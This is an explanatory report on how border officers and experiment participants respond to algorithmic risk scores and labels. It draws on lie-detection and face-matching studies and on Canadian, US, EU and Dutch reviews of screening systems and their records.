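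Another 2,040 people in the United States then each read one statement online and decided whether it was a lie. They knew that half of the statements were lies. A correct answer earned them £0.50, and an accusation put the writer's bonus at risk. The researchers divided the readers into four groups of 510. One group had no software, and another always saw the software's label, "true" or "false". Readers in the other two groups could request the label for £0.05, but in one of them the software then turned out to be unavailable.

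The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of accusations:

| Condition | Liars accused (of 255) | Honest writers accused (of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 40 | 58 |
| Label shown to everyone | 94 | 61 |
| Label available on request | 83 | 79 |
| Software alone | 206 | 120 |

Without software, readers accused 19 percent of writers and were right about 46 percent of the statements, no better than guessing. When everyone saw the label, readers caught more than twice as many liars and accused hardly any more honest people. This is a good result for the software, and it suggests that such advice doesn't always make people more unfair. Readers also accused far fewer honest writers than they would have by always following the software, which labelled almost half of them as liars.

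The label influenced readers more than a simple count of agreements suggests. Readers without software believed about 81 percent of the statements. Those who saw "true" were only slightly more trusting, agreeing with the label 87 percent of the time. Those who saw "false" agreed with it only 40 percent of the time, but they still made accusations about twice as often as readers without software. An authority that counted only how often guards agreed with a flag would likewise underestimate the flag's influence.

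About a third of readers paid for the label when they had the choice. Of those who received the label "false", 85 percent made an accusation. Readers who asked for the label do not seem to have been unusually suspicious. Those who asked but could not get it accused 28 percent of writers, compared with 21 percent among readers who did not ask, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment gives little support for hiding the score until a guard requests it, because the few guards who did request it might follow it almost every time. However, people who pay for advice have already decided that it is worth having, and von Schenk and colleagues suspect that more people would request free advice but would follow it less often.

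Border guards may also be less reluctant to accuse anyone than the readers were. A guard can send Daniela to a second-line check without calling her a liar, and asking suspicious questions is part of the job.

### A label next to two faces

Face matching is a cleaner test of influence, because researchers can attach the same label to correct and incorrect answers. For *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave paper questionnaires to 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain they showed different people to absolutely certain they showed the same person.

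One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" in half of these questionnaires and "different people" in the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

The labels hardly affected average accuracy, which stayed between 73 and 75 percent, but they changed which errors people made. When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly accepted them as the same person 25 percent of the time if the label was "same person" and 17 percent if it was "different people". When the photographs showed the same person, volunteers recognised this 72 percent of the time with the "same person" label and 66 percent with the "different people" label. At a passport desk, eight more of every hundred impostors would go undetected with the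 "same person" label than with the other.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out what had changed in the volunteers' judgement. It separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the standard a person applies, here how similar two faces must look before the person calls them the same. If H is the share of genuine pairs that people accept and F the share of false pairs, then

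ability = z(H) − z(F)

standard = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Ability was 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference small enough to be chance. The standard rose from 0.05 to 0.27. So the volunteers probably looked at the faces just as carefully as before, but wanted more similarity before they accepted a pair that had the label "different people".

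The shift was modest for most pairs, averaging 0.39 of a step on the scale. Around the middle of the scale it was a full step, enough to change an answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) later found that an algorithm's answer had more influence when the people in the photographs wore masks, which make faces harder to compare.

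If people rely more on advice when their own evidence is poor, risk scores may have more influence than these labels did, because a guard has less evidence to check a score against. But no experiment here compares the two kinds of advice directly.

Labels influenced the volunteers equally whether they came from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18 percent) than a computer's (8 percent). What looks like deference to machines may therefore be partly deference to any earlier opinion. A guard may be as reluctant to overrule an analyst's note as to overrule a risk score.

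### Officials and stereotypes

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in the public sector, in Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether the first group followed the prediction more than the second.

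There was no sign, among 605 participants in the first experiment or 904 in the second, that people followed mistaken advice more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Participants may still have followed bad advice, but equally often from both sources. Replacing the software with a human analyst would therefore not necessarily make officials more critical.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. A rule telling officials to trust machines less would not remove selective adherence, because they already distrust the machine in some cases and choose those cases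 unfairly.

Suppose software flags 80 honest travellers from each of two groups, and guards dismiss half of the flags in the first group but only a quarter in the second. The guards then send 40 honest travellers from the first group to a second-line check and 60 from the second. An audit of the software would not reveal this difference, because the software treated both groups the same. A total count of overrides would not reveal it either, because it would combine both groups into a single figure of 60.

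A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but also no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, with the help of an algorithm that had discriminatory effects. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens, or they may have known which answer would look bad. A single survey also can't show how long such alertness lasts.

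In a related study, Dutch police officers using a realistic mock system for predictive policing trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition (*‘Just like I thought’*, 2023). This is a little reassuring, because an officer with sound intuition can correct the software when it is wrong. But if the officer is prejudiced, even a fair system will do little to change the decision.

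The Dutch officers followed advice that confirmed what they thought, the experts in the American and European deception studies often resisted advice that did not confirm their view, and Howard's volunteers moved somewhat towards whatever label they saw. These results are too varied to say simply that officials defer to machines. The same guard could respond in all three ways, and the response may depend largely on whether the guard already has an opinion when the score appears.

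### Judging before the advice appears

In iBorderCtrl's design, the guard sees the score before asking any questions. The score could influence the decision by changing the guard's standard, as the labels did in Howard's experiment. It could also change the evidence, because a guard who knows that the webcam interview went badly will ask different questions and hear different answers. Experiments with photographs or written statements measure only the effect on the standard, since participants see the same material whatever they suspect.

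One apparent solution is to ask people for their own opinion before showing them the advice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used this order with 129 lay people from the United States. Each participant decided whether each of 78 pairs of faces showed the same person. The pairs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and could change their own. They knew that the system was correct for 92.3 percent of the pairs.

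Participants' first answers were correct 65.3 percent of the time and their final answers 78.9 percent. The machine's advice helped, but they would have scored 13 percentage points higher by copying it every time.

Giving their own answer first did not protect participants from the system's mistakes. The published counts imply that when the system correctly contradicted them, they changed their answer about half the time. On the pairs that the system got wrong, a good share of those who had been right gave up their correct answer, and accuracy fell by 31 percent of its initial level after ten seconds' viewing and by about 45 percent after two or five seconds. Participants were therefore only somewhat more likely to accept the system's correction when it was right than when it was wrong.

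Participants' confidence in their first answers mattered more. When the system was wrong, those who had only guessed switched to its answer on 33 percent of pairs, compared with 7 percent for those who had felt certain. The figures were almost the same when the system was right. Confident first answers were more often correct, so participants could reasonably use their confidence to judge whether they needed help, but not whether the system's answer was right.

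It would not be fair to compare Hua's participants, who all judged first, with Howard's, who all saw the label at once, because the studies differed in other ways too. Howard's labels were right half the time, while Hua's system was right over 90 percent of the time, and only Hua's participants knew how accurate the advice was.

A better test keeps the advice the same and changes when people see it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) did this with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Some saw the AI system's findings from the start, while others had to enter a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the system less often, whether or not it was right. They also found it less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

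So judging first can make people more independent without making them better at recognising errors. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the advice is. If only 14 percent of flags are correct, as in the earlier calculation for iBorderCtrl's detector, a guard who disagrees with them more often will usually be right to do so. With a face matcher as good as Hua's, disagreeing more often would mostly add mistakes. An authority therefore needs to know what share of its flags are correct before it decides whether guards should make their own judgement before or after seeing them.

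The experiment by Elkins and colleagues suggests another drawback. People who have just stated an opinion have a reason to defend it, and an experienced guard may do so more vigorously than a volunteer would. Guards might be less defensive about a private note than about an answer their colleagues can see, but that is a guess.

Recording a provisional answer may add little time. The radiologists who did so did not take longer overall, which surprised the researchers. At a booth, the guard would have to record a first view of every traveller, because a request that appeared only for flagged travellers would reveal the flag. If this took ten seconds per traveller, it would add almost three hours of work per 1,000 travellers. That is a lot for a busy airport, but much less than the 179 hours that second-line checks of all 269 flagged travellers would take in the earlier example.

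Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that force people to think before they rely on AI advice, including one in which users decide first and then see the advice. With 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply adding explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so guards might dislike them too. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't, so they may be least useful for the guards who need prompting to think.

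Even if a guard's first opinion does not improve the final decision, a reviewer could use it to see whether the guard had found a reason for concern before the flag appeared.

A formula could also combine the first opinion with the machine's result. Hua and colleagues cite research in which such combinations of independent judgements were more accurate than either humans or algorithms alone. Such a formula works for choosing whom to check further, but not for refusing entry, which needs precise reasons.

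### Explanations, error rates and reasons

The evidence that explanations help is weak, although designers often propose them as a remedy. In the experiment with Dutch police officers, explanations had no effect on trust in the recommendations. The law enforcement officers who used Jensen's deception aid often skipped the explanations. Showing the parts of a score, as the TRESSPASS interfaces did, may be more useful than explaining how an algorithm works, because it gives the guard something to ask about.

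*Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-aided Credibility Assessment* (Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins, 2009) tested aids for detecting deception that used automated analysis of language, the observer's own impressions, or both. The aid that combined the two performed better than those that used only one. Entering their impressions made users more willing to accept the aid's recommendation, but only people who used the purely linguistic version became more accurate themselves.

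This is awkward for border authorities that want guards to feel involved. A guard who types "seemed nervous" into a system and then receives a high score may take the score as confirmation, even though it is partly based on that entry.

Hua's participants knew exactly how accurate the system was and still used its advice poorly. Telling people how often the system is wrong seems the easiest remedy, but the experiment cannot show whether this helped, because there was no group without the information. In an earlier experiment that Hua and colleagues describe, people got some answers wrong even when the system's advice was always correct.

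Which error rate people consider may matter more than how precise it is. In the lie detection experiment, readers who expected more false accusations from the software were less likely to request its label, while their belief about its overall accuracy made no detectable difference. The researchers asked about these beliefs only at the end, so the choice may have shaped the beliefs rather than the reverse. Still, the finding is a further reason to tell guards how many flags turn out to be wrong.

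The AI Act's duty to make human overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little on its own. In another face-matching experiment, by Fysh and Bindemann, an invented algorithm gave the right answer for 60 percent of pairs, the wrong one for 20 percent and none for the rest. Participants followed its labels even though the researchers had told them to ignore them. Ignoring a label is a stricter demand than treating it with caution, so training overseers to be cautious could work better than this experiment suggests.

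The closest evidence on making guards explain their overrides comes from research on accountability in general. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants were accountable whether or not they agreed with the machine. The result therefore supports asking guards for reasons both when they follow the machine's advice and when they override it, or in a random sample of cases, more than it supports asking only about overrides.

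### Queues, rare lies and supervisors

Experiments can put people under time pressure, but they rarely include a queue of travellers. Hua's participants had as little as two seconds to look at the faces, then as long as they liked to answer. They changed their answer on 17.7 percent of pairs when they had two seconds and 14.8 percent when they had ten. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when they had less time, but there were only two such errors at each speed. An earlier experiment by the same team, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern, but the result was not statistically significant.

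Guards have more time than that for each traveller, with reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds at passport control. But they also have to handle documents, listen to answers and watch the people next in line. Disagreeing with a flag may take more effort as a shift goes on, an effect that a 20-minute online task cannot reproduce.

Lies and impostors are also far more common in most of these experiments than at a real border. Half of the statements in the lie detection study were false. If readers who saw the software's label judged 1,000 statements in the same way, and only 50 were lies, they would accuse about 18 liars and 227 honest people. They would presumably accuse fewer people if they knew that lies were rare, but they might miss more lies.

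*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) deals with face checks in which impostors are rare. Its results suggest that a machine's advice can help people notice the occasional impostor but can also bias them. The advice may help a guard who has not seen a forged passport in months to keep the possibility in mind.

Guards also face different stakes from the volunteers. A reader who wrongly accused someone lost a chance of £0.50 and put a stranger's small bonus at risk. A guard who admits a dangerous person may face an inquiry, but one who delays a harmless traveller will probably hear nothing about it. This could make guards follow a flag more often than the volunteers did, even if they trust it less. That might change if a supervisor asked about needless referrals as well as missed threats, but none of the face-matching or lie detection experiments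 included such a supervisor.

Participants also had no time to form habits. Each reader judged one statement, and the face-matching tasks took no more than about half an hour. Howard and colleagues expect that officers who see many failed matches with innocent explanations may start explaining them away and routinely overruling the machine. The same could happen with risk scores if most flagged travellers turn out to be harmless, so a guard who defers to the score at first might ignore it within a year.

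## Records and reviews of systems in use

An authority that runs a screening system can study real travellers in large numbers and officers who have used the system for years, neither of which the experiments had. But experimenters know the right answer to every case, while a border authority learns whether a traveller was breaking the rules only if somebody checks. To find out how well a score works and what officers add to it, the authority would have to record when officers depart from the score and examine some travellers whom neither the software nor an officer suspected.

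### Canada's air passengers

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviewed the border agency's air passenger programme as it operated between November 2020 and September 2021. It examined all the active scenarios, the supporting documents for 12 of them and a sample of 83 targets, and attended a live demonstration at the National Targeting Centre. The programme had the equivalent of 92 full-time staff and received data on 33.9 million travellers in 2019–20, or about 370,000 per staff member, so most passengers get only an automated check.

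Staff use two methods to decide which passengers get closer scrutiny. The automated method compares passengers with scenarios, which are the agency's sets of indicators. In the manual method, a targeting officer picks a flight that seems risky from the day's arrivals and then picks passengers from its list. According to NSIRA, officers base these choices on a personal "mental model" of a high-risk flight or passenger.

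Either way, a targeting officer then assesses the passenger more fully. In 2019–20, only 15 percent of the passengers selected for this assessment became targets. The 85 percent whom officers dropped is the closest measure in the Canadian records of how often officers disagree with the software, though it includes passengers whom officers had selected by hand.

The officer at the airport has less freedom to disagree, because NSIRA describes the referrals that follow a target as mandatory.

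### Written scenarios and mental models

When NSIRA tried to check compliance with a legal limit on the use of booking data, it found that the software had left better records than the officers who selected passengers by hand. Canadian regulations allow the border agency to use this data only to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious transnational crime, and the agency's policy is to apply this limit across the whole programme.

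The reviewers could read a form for each automated scenario, stating which violation the scenario was meant to find. All the scenarios served purposes that customs law permits. However, the forms for at least 28 scenarios did not explain why the violation was serious enough to meet the regulations, which require an offence punishable by at least four years in prison. Arriving without the right documents, for example, carries a sentence of at most two years.

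Officers did not have to record why they had manually selected a flight or a passenger, so the reviewers tried to infer the reasons from the targets. In 29 of 59 sampled targets, they could infer the suspected offence and confirm that it was terrorism or a serious transnational crime. The other 30 were too vague for the reviewers to tell whether they were lawful. Even a clear target may not show the original reason for a selection, because the officer's concern may have changed during the assessment. Officers issued no target for passengers they selected and then dropped.

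According to a CBSA manual, the agency's passenger information system logs every time an officer queries or reviews passenger data, so that this use can be audited. An auditor could learn from the log that an officer had opened Daniela's booking, but not what had looked suspicious about it.

Automated selection is open to review, an advantage that its critics can easily overlook. A reviewer can read a scenario, ask for the evidence behind it and count what it led to. Nobody else can inspect an experienced officer's mental model, although it may well be more accurate.

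When the reviewers inspected the scenarios, they found inadequate justification for 11 of the 12 in their sample. In each of those 11, the supporting documents omitted at least one of the indicators the scenario used. Four scenarios relied on information more than five years old, and for nine the agency could not find some of the documents it had cited. One drew on speculative claims in a newspaper opinion piece. For four, the file contained no evidence that the indicators had ever coincided with a confirmed violation.

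The twelfth scenario was based on a clear pattern in a large number of confirmed violations. So the agency could justify a scenario properly when it had the evidence and put it in one place.

### How often a target leads to something

On average, a quarter of all targets led to what the agency calls a "resultant" examination, one that ended in enforcement action or useful intelligence. The share ranged from 4.8 to 72.7 percent among the scenarios in the sample.

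The share is much lower when measured against all the passengers the software selected. In many scenarios, fewer than 5 percent of the passengers who matched produced a result. At the average rates, 1,000 selected passengers would lead to 150 targets, and a quarter of those would produce a result. That is about 37 people, or just under 4 percent.

An airport officer can expect about one in four targets to lead to a result, whereas fewer than one in twenty matches from the software alone would do so. Someone who knows only that "the system" picked out a passenger cannot tell which rate applies. Knowing the particular scenario's record would help the officer even more, since targets from the best scenario in the sample were fifteen times as productive as those from the worst.

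A quarter also overstates how often the suspicion was correct (the positive predictive value in the strict sense), though it is impossible to say by how much. NSIRA points out that a result does not always mean a confirmed violation, and that many scenarios led to results on a different matter from the one that had prompted the target. If an officer searches a suspected drug courier and finds too much undeclared cash instead, the target counts as a success, although the suspicion was wrong.

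Three of the 12 scenarios produced no results in the two years NSIRA examined. The reviewers accept that this is not necessarily a failing if the threat is rare but serious. A scenario meant to find terrorists could go years without finding one and still be worth having, but a useless scenario would have the same record.

Some scenarios did well one year and much worse the next. The agency attributed this to the pandemic, which had changed who was travelling and why. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means an indicator can stop working within months, and officers at the booth would probably be slow to notice.

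CBSA has since set a goal, in its *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan*, that at least 18 percent of examined traveller targets should lead to a result. This is lower than the average NSIRA found, although the two figures may not be based on the same things. Managers could reach the goal by improving the indicators or by issuing no targets in doubtful cases, and it would be impossible to tell which from the percentage alone.

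The targeting officers are just as hard to judge. They drop 85 percent of the passengers they assess, and a quarter of the rest turn out to be of interest. The officers are choosing well if hardly any of the dropped passengers would have been of interest, but no better than chance if about a quarter would have been. The records would look the same in both cases, and the agency does not track cases in which an untargeted passenger later turns out to have broken the rules.

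### Which passengers the scenarios select

NSIRA was also concerned about whom these checks burden. Selected passengers lose time and privacy, and the same person may be selected repeatedly. Many of the indicators are, or are closely related to, characteristics on which Canadian law restricts unequal treatment, such as age, sex and national or ethnic origin.

In a note to one of its evaluations, CBSA states that the targeting centre does not use gender by itself as an indicator. This does not resolve NSIRA's concern, which was mostly about combinations of indicators. Some scenarios included behavioural indicators so broad that they excluded almost nobody, such as travelling on a passport. When a scenario combines such an indicator with nationality and age, it in practice selects people by nationality and age alone.

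Each national security scenario had its own mix of indicators, but when the reviewers looked at the scenarios together, they also found a disproportionate concentration on one passenger profile, which is blacked out in the published text. The agency regularly reviewed scenarios one at a time, but it was unclear whether anyone there regularly checked their combined effect.

NSIRA found a risk of discrimination because the agency could not justify many of its indicators and had not collected data showing which groups they affected. It did not conclude that the programme discriminated. Targeting officers had received no specific training in human rights. NSIRA recommended better records, stronger oversight and demographic data, which a separate unit should hold so that targeting officers could not see it while selecting passengers. The published review does not include a response from the agency.

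CBSA ran into the same lack of data in its own *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, which uses the Canadian government's method for studying how a policy affects different groups. The evaluators had difficulty calculating how often examinations of each group produced a result, because the agency had not fully linked its data on passengers, referrals and enforcement. The section on gender reports no general sign that a certain group was disproportionately referred or searched, but adds that a group was more likely to be selected for customs examinations at airports. The names of the groups are blacked out in the public text.

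### The Traveller Compliance Indicator

Canadian officers at land crossings have no passenger lists, and CBSA's *Fact sheets* (2026), prepared for a parliamentary committee, explain that they cannot know who is about to arrive. The fact sheets also report that 42 million travellers, more than half of the total, came by road in 2025. The Traveller Compliance Indicator is meant to give officers some information to act on when a car pulls up. It is the closest working example of a score that an officer sees before deciding whether to refer a traveller.

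*Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (Moosapeta, 2025), an article on a site linked to an immigration law firm, lists some of the inputs: previous crossings, means of transport, whether the traveller is alone, type of identification and licence plate. The agency developed the indicator from five years of its own data. The software compares each traveller with patterns of compliance and produces a score and a flag that shows the officer whether the traveller matches one.

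CBSA has been testing the indicator at six land crossings since 2023 and plans to use it at all of them by late 2027. Its fact sheets of April 2026 list the indicator as delivered, which probably means only that the software is ready, because a new computer system for officers was still to come. CBSA planned to start using that system at four highway crossings in summer 2026 and to introduce it at all 117 highway and nine ferry crossings from early 2027. The system will show officers "AI-driven information" to help them decide whether to release or refer someone. This information presumably includes the indicator.

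Officers will also be able to refer travellers electronically and send details to the colleagues doing the second-line check. The electronic referral would be a convenient place to record whether the officer had their own reasons or was just following the flag. Recording why an officer released a flagged traveller would need a separate step, because a release generates no referral.

The experiments give some support both to the agency, which insists that officers make the decision, and to Ebrahim Bagheri, the University of Toronto professor who expected officers to defer to the tool. The pilot could provide much better evidence if the agency compared each score with what the officer did next. But after about three years of testing, no results from it have surfaced, including on how often officers disagreed with the tool.

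According to CP24, the agency also expects the indicator to reduce the number of referrals that end without a violation. Judging that result also requires the number of violations found. Suppose a crossing refers 1,000 travellers a month and finds 100 violations, so 900 referrals are fruitless. With the indicator, it refers 600 and finds 80, so 520 are fruitless. That would spare 380 innocent people a search, but the crossing would also find 20 fewer violations. Unless the agency checked some of the travellers whom officers now release, it could not tell whether there were fewer smugglers or officers were missing more of them. Figures that the agency gave CTV News, whose report CP24 carried, showed that the number of second-line checks had been largely steady or falling over the past year, which is compatible with either explanation.

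Canadian federal rules generally require agencies to assess the impact of automated systems that support decisions about people, and to publish the results. The border agency has done this for other tools. Its assessment of the programme for travellers who report their arrival remotely is on the Open Government Portal, and its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for the Export Compliance Dashboard describes a tool that gives officers a risk score for outgoing shipments.

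No published assessment of the Traveller Compliance Indicator was found, though one may exist. Moosapeta mentions a report to the Treasury Board, the body that makes these rules, in which the agency acknowledged that an officer who acts on an inaccurate flag could cause longer-term effects. The indicator uses records of past crossings and enforcement, so one mistake could affect later scores. If Daniela were referred by mistake and the software counted any earlier referral against her, the mistake would worsen her next score. Her next score might be better if the software took into account that the officers had found nothing.

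Canada also has a new public register of AI in the federal government. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), it covers details such as a system's purpose, its intended or current use and whether a vendor built it. A reader could learn from an entry what a tool is for, but would need different information to judge how well it works or how much officers rely on it.

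Bagheri also objected that software trained on historical data can pick up old biases and amplify them. The agency answered that it would monitor the tool's performance across different groups. This is the right thing to measure, but the agency's own evaluators had trouble calculating such figures for existing checks. Bagheri doubted that a system's builders can find its biases, since they have already done their best to avoid them, and called for independent scrutiny. Castanet's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* reports that NSIRA is now studying how Canada's security agencies use AI. A review of the indicator would be more useful before 2027 than after the national roll-out.

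### Counts from the United States and the EU

In the United States, Customs and Border Protection screens travellers with the Automated Targeting System. The government's privacy assessments describe it as a tool to support officers, who make the decisions. According to these assessments, the system gives cargo a score but checks travellers for matches with watchlists, warrants, earlier records and rules about suspicious patterns. Its screening of travellers therefore resembles Canada's air scenarios more than the compliance score.

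The department has since publicised its use of machine learning as well. In one case, a model flagged a car because of its crossing history, and officers found more than 75 kilograms of drugs in it. That was a good referral, but judging the model also requires knowing how many other cars it flagged and how many of those were carrying nothing.

In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap when it examined the programmes that screen air passengers before they leave for the United States. The programmes had stopped about 22,000 high-risk travellers in the 2015 fiscal year, but Customs and Border Protection had not evaluated the programmes as a whole using performance measures and baselines.

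The same agency has also used random checks to estimate how many violators were getting through. In 2007 the auditors described a programme in which officers thoroughly examined randomly selected travellers for this purpose. The estimate for 2006 was several thousand, in a year when officers turned away more than 200,000 people. These figures are old, and they concern border inspections as a whole rather than the targeting software. But the agency could test the software in the same way, by comparing the results for randomly selected travellers with the system's predictions about them.

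Public figures for the European Union show how many matches analysts uphold on review. In its 2020 evaluation of the Passenger Name Record Directive, the European Commission reported that automated processing picked out 0.59 percent of passengers in 2019, and that the national units passed on the data of 0.11 percent to other authorities after review. The units' analysts rejected about four matches in five, close to the share the Court of Justice considered in *Ligue des droits humains*.

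Canadian and European analysts both reject more than 80 percent of the matches they review, which suggests that they do not approve matches automatically, though many of the rejections may be easy. For example, an analyst can reject a match between a passenger and a wanted man who share a name but were born thirty years apart without questioning the software's assessment. The rejection rates would be more informative if the authorities reported name matches and profile matches separately, because analysts can settle a profile match only by deciding how suspicious someone's behaviour is.

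The European count also ends before the border guard's work begins. An analyst who forwards a case judges that it deserves attention, but the suspicion may still be wrong. These two percentages give no information about the 99,410 passengers in every 100,000 whom the software did not pick out.

### What referral records leave out

Suppose 10,000 travellers cross a border where officers see a flag but are free to ignore it. All the numbers here are invented.

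| Flag and officer's decision | Travellers | Examined | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, referred | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| Flagged, released | 50 | 0 | Unknown |
| Not flagged, referred | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Not flagged, released | 9,600 | 0 | Unknown |

One in five referrals of flagged travellers leads to a violation, compared with one in ten referrals of unflagged travellers. The unflagged travellers in this comparison are the few whom an officer found suspicious, so their violation rate is weak evidence about the thousands whom officers released. The comparison therefore does not show that a flag doubles the chance of finding a violation.

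Suppose second-line officers examine a random 480 of the 9,600 unflagged travellers. If they find two violations, there are probably about 40 in the whole group, which makes violations roughly 25 to 30 times as common among flagged travellers and the flag very useful. If they find 72, about 15 percent of the group are breaking the rules and the flag is almost useless, although the table would be the same as in the first case.

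Whether officers were right to override the flag depends on what an examination of the 50 flagged travellers they released would have found. Ten violations would mean that the officers chose among flagged travellers no better than chance, while none would mean that they corrected the software well. An authority that records overrides but never examines any of these travellers can tell how independent its officers are, but not whether their overrides improve decisions.

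NSIRA made the same criticism of the Canadian air programme. The border agency did not track the results of random referrals, so it could not tell how its targeting compared with picking passengers at random. Such a comparison would also protect staff from confirmation bias, because a few memorable seizures can make an indicator look better than it is.

For goods, the agency does publish a comparison. In the three most recent years covered by its plan for 2026–27, selective examinations of travellers' goods produced results at 15.8, 17.3 and 13.7 times the rate of random ones. This is good evidence that Canadian officers and systems together choose far better than chance. The comparison does not separate the software's contribution from the officers', and it concerns what people carry rather than whether they may enter. Still, the agency already has staff who select travellers at random and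 keep the results, so it could build on that work if it extended the method to scores.

### When the records train the next score

Missing comparisons can also distort the score, because developers often use old records to build it. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 10,000 drivers each include 200 people carrying undeclared goods. Officers search 10 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, choosing at random within each group, and detect every violation among the drivers they search. The records then show 20 violators in the first group and 10 in the second. A program that treats every unsearched driver as compliant will rate drivers in the first group as twice as risky, although both groups carry undeclared goods at the same rate.

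If officers then divided their searches in proportion to these apparent risks, the error would persist but not grow. A threshold can make it grow because most flags go to the higher-scoring group. If officers now search 12 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, they will find 24 violators in the first and six in the second. The next version of the program will rate the first kind of driver as four times as risky, and each version would seem to confirm the previous one.

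In this example, developers could solve the problem by training the program only on drivers whom officers searched, since 2 percent of those drivers in each group were violators. This works only because the officers chose blindly. Real officers pick people who seem nervous or tell an odd story, so the records also reflect how well officers spot violators in each group. Moosapeta describes the Canadian indicator without saying which records its developers counted as compliant.

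Random checks would give developers a sample not shaped by earlier suspicions, and for common violations the sample need not be large. If Canada examined one in every 1,000 people who arrive by road, it would check about 42,000 a year, or roughly one a day at each of the 117 highway crossings. If 0.2 percent of them had broken a rule, officers would find about 84 violations, enough to estimate the true rate to within about a fifth. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 7,000 hours of officers' time. They would also inconvenience tens of thousands of people who were not under suspicion, though random selection would spread that burden evenly.

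The method fails for very rare threats. If one traveller in a million is planning an attack, 42,000 random checks will almost certainly find none, so an authority has to judge a scenario aimed at such a threat by the quality of the intelligence behind it. The missing documents in the Canadian files are therefore more serious for national security scenarios than for those about undeclared alcohol.

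The comparison also depends on how thoroughly officers search each car. If they know that one driver was flagged and another selected at random, they will probably search the flagged driver's car more carefully and find more in it, which would make the score look more accurate than it is. An authority could avoid this by not telling second-line officers why a driver was selected. But the officers would then lose details that help them ask the right questions, and they could be in danger if they weren't told that a driver was suspected of hiding a weapon.

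## What officers and travellers report

Referral records show what officers did, but rarely why. To find out, a few researchers have ridden along with border police, interviewed analysts or spent months at a crossing. *Mobility, control and technology in border areas* (Dekkers, 2019) described empirical insight into border practice as scarce. Most of the fieldwork is now about ten years old. Some officers in these studies took almost no notice of their software, while others felt they had to obey it. The rules they worked under probably explain more of that difference than their trust in computers does.

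### Dutch officers and the motorway cameras

Between October 2013 and March 2015, researchers joined the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, the military police who guard the Dutch borders, on 57 tours of duty near Belgium and Germany. The officers stop selected vehicles to look for irregular migrants, false identities and people smugglers. *Objectivity and Accountability in Migration Control using Risk Assessment Tools* (Dekkers, van der Woude and Koulish, 2018) draws on 800 hours of observation, forms describing 330 stops, 13 focus groups with officers and 18 interviews with policy staff.

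A camera system called Amigo-boras photographed the front of each passing vehicle and compared it with risk profiles. An officer at a computer checked each match and alerted colleagues by the road, who decided whether to stop the vehicle. According to official documents, the system would make selection faster and more objective.

In practice, the system recognised little more than the country on the licence plate. The profiles also described the people in the vehicle, for example by age and sex, but officers had to look for those features themselves. A profile linking Bulgarians with human trafficking appeared in 74.6 percent of 3,282 entries in the force's records, and similar profiles for Romanians and Hungarians appeared almost as often. Officers complained that the cameras flagged elderly people and families on holiday.

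Only 10 of the 330 stops followed a flag. Officers regularly let flagged vehicles pass, and when they did stop one, they often said they would have picked it even without the flag.

Ten of the 330 stops came from camera flags. The cameras were not in use on every shift, and Dekkers and colleagues do not report how many vehicles the cameras flagged, so the share of flags that officers acted on is unknown. It would be half if the cameras flagged 20 vehicles, but only one in a hundred if they flagged 1,000.

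The officers' claim that they would have stopped the same vehicles without the flag is also hard to verify. An officer who knows that the system flagged a van can easily find something odd about it. The force could have tested the claim by withholding a random half of the flags. If the officers were right, they would have stopped the vehicles with hidden flags about as often as those whose flags they saw.

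The officers' confidence does not show that their selections were better than the cameras'. IamExpat's *Court bans racial profiling by Dutch military police during border checks* reports that the ruling in Mpanzu Bamenga's case also covered these roadside checks. One of the force's profiles was a "Nigerian money smuggler", a well-dressed, fast-moving person of "non-Dutch appearance". The motorway cameras could not detect who was in a car, so on the road only an officer could have selected anyone by skin colour. The ruling came years after the fieldwork and may have changed how officers choose.

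### When staff depart from a recommendation

The Marechaussee could not say how often its officers acted on the cameras' flags, because it kept the flags in one database and the results of checks in another. An officer accused of stopping someone unfairly could claim that the system had picked the car, and a supervisor would have had to match the two databases by hand to check the claim.

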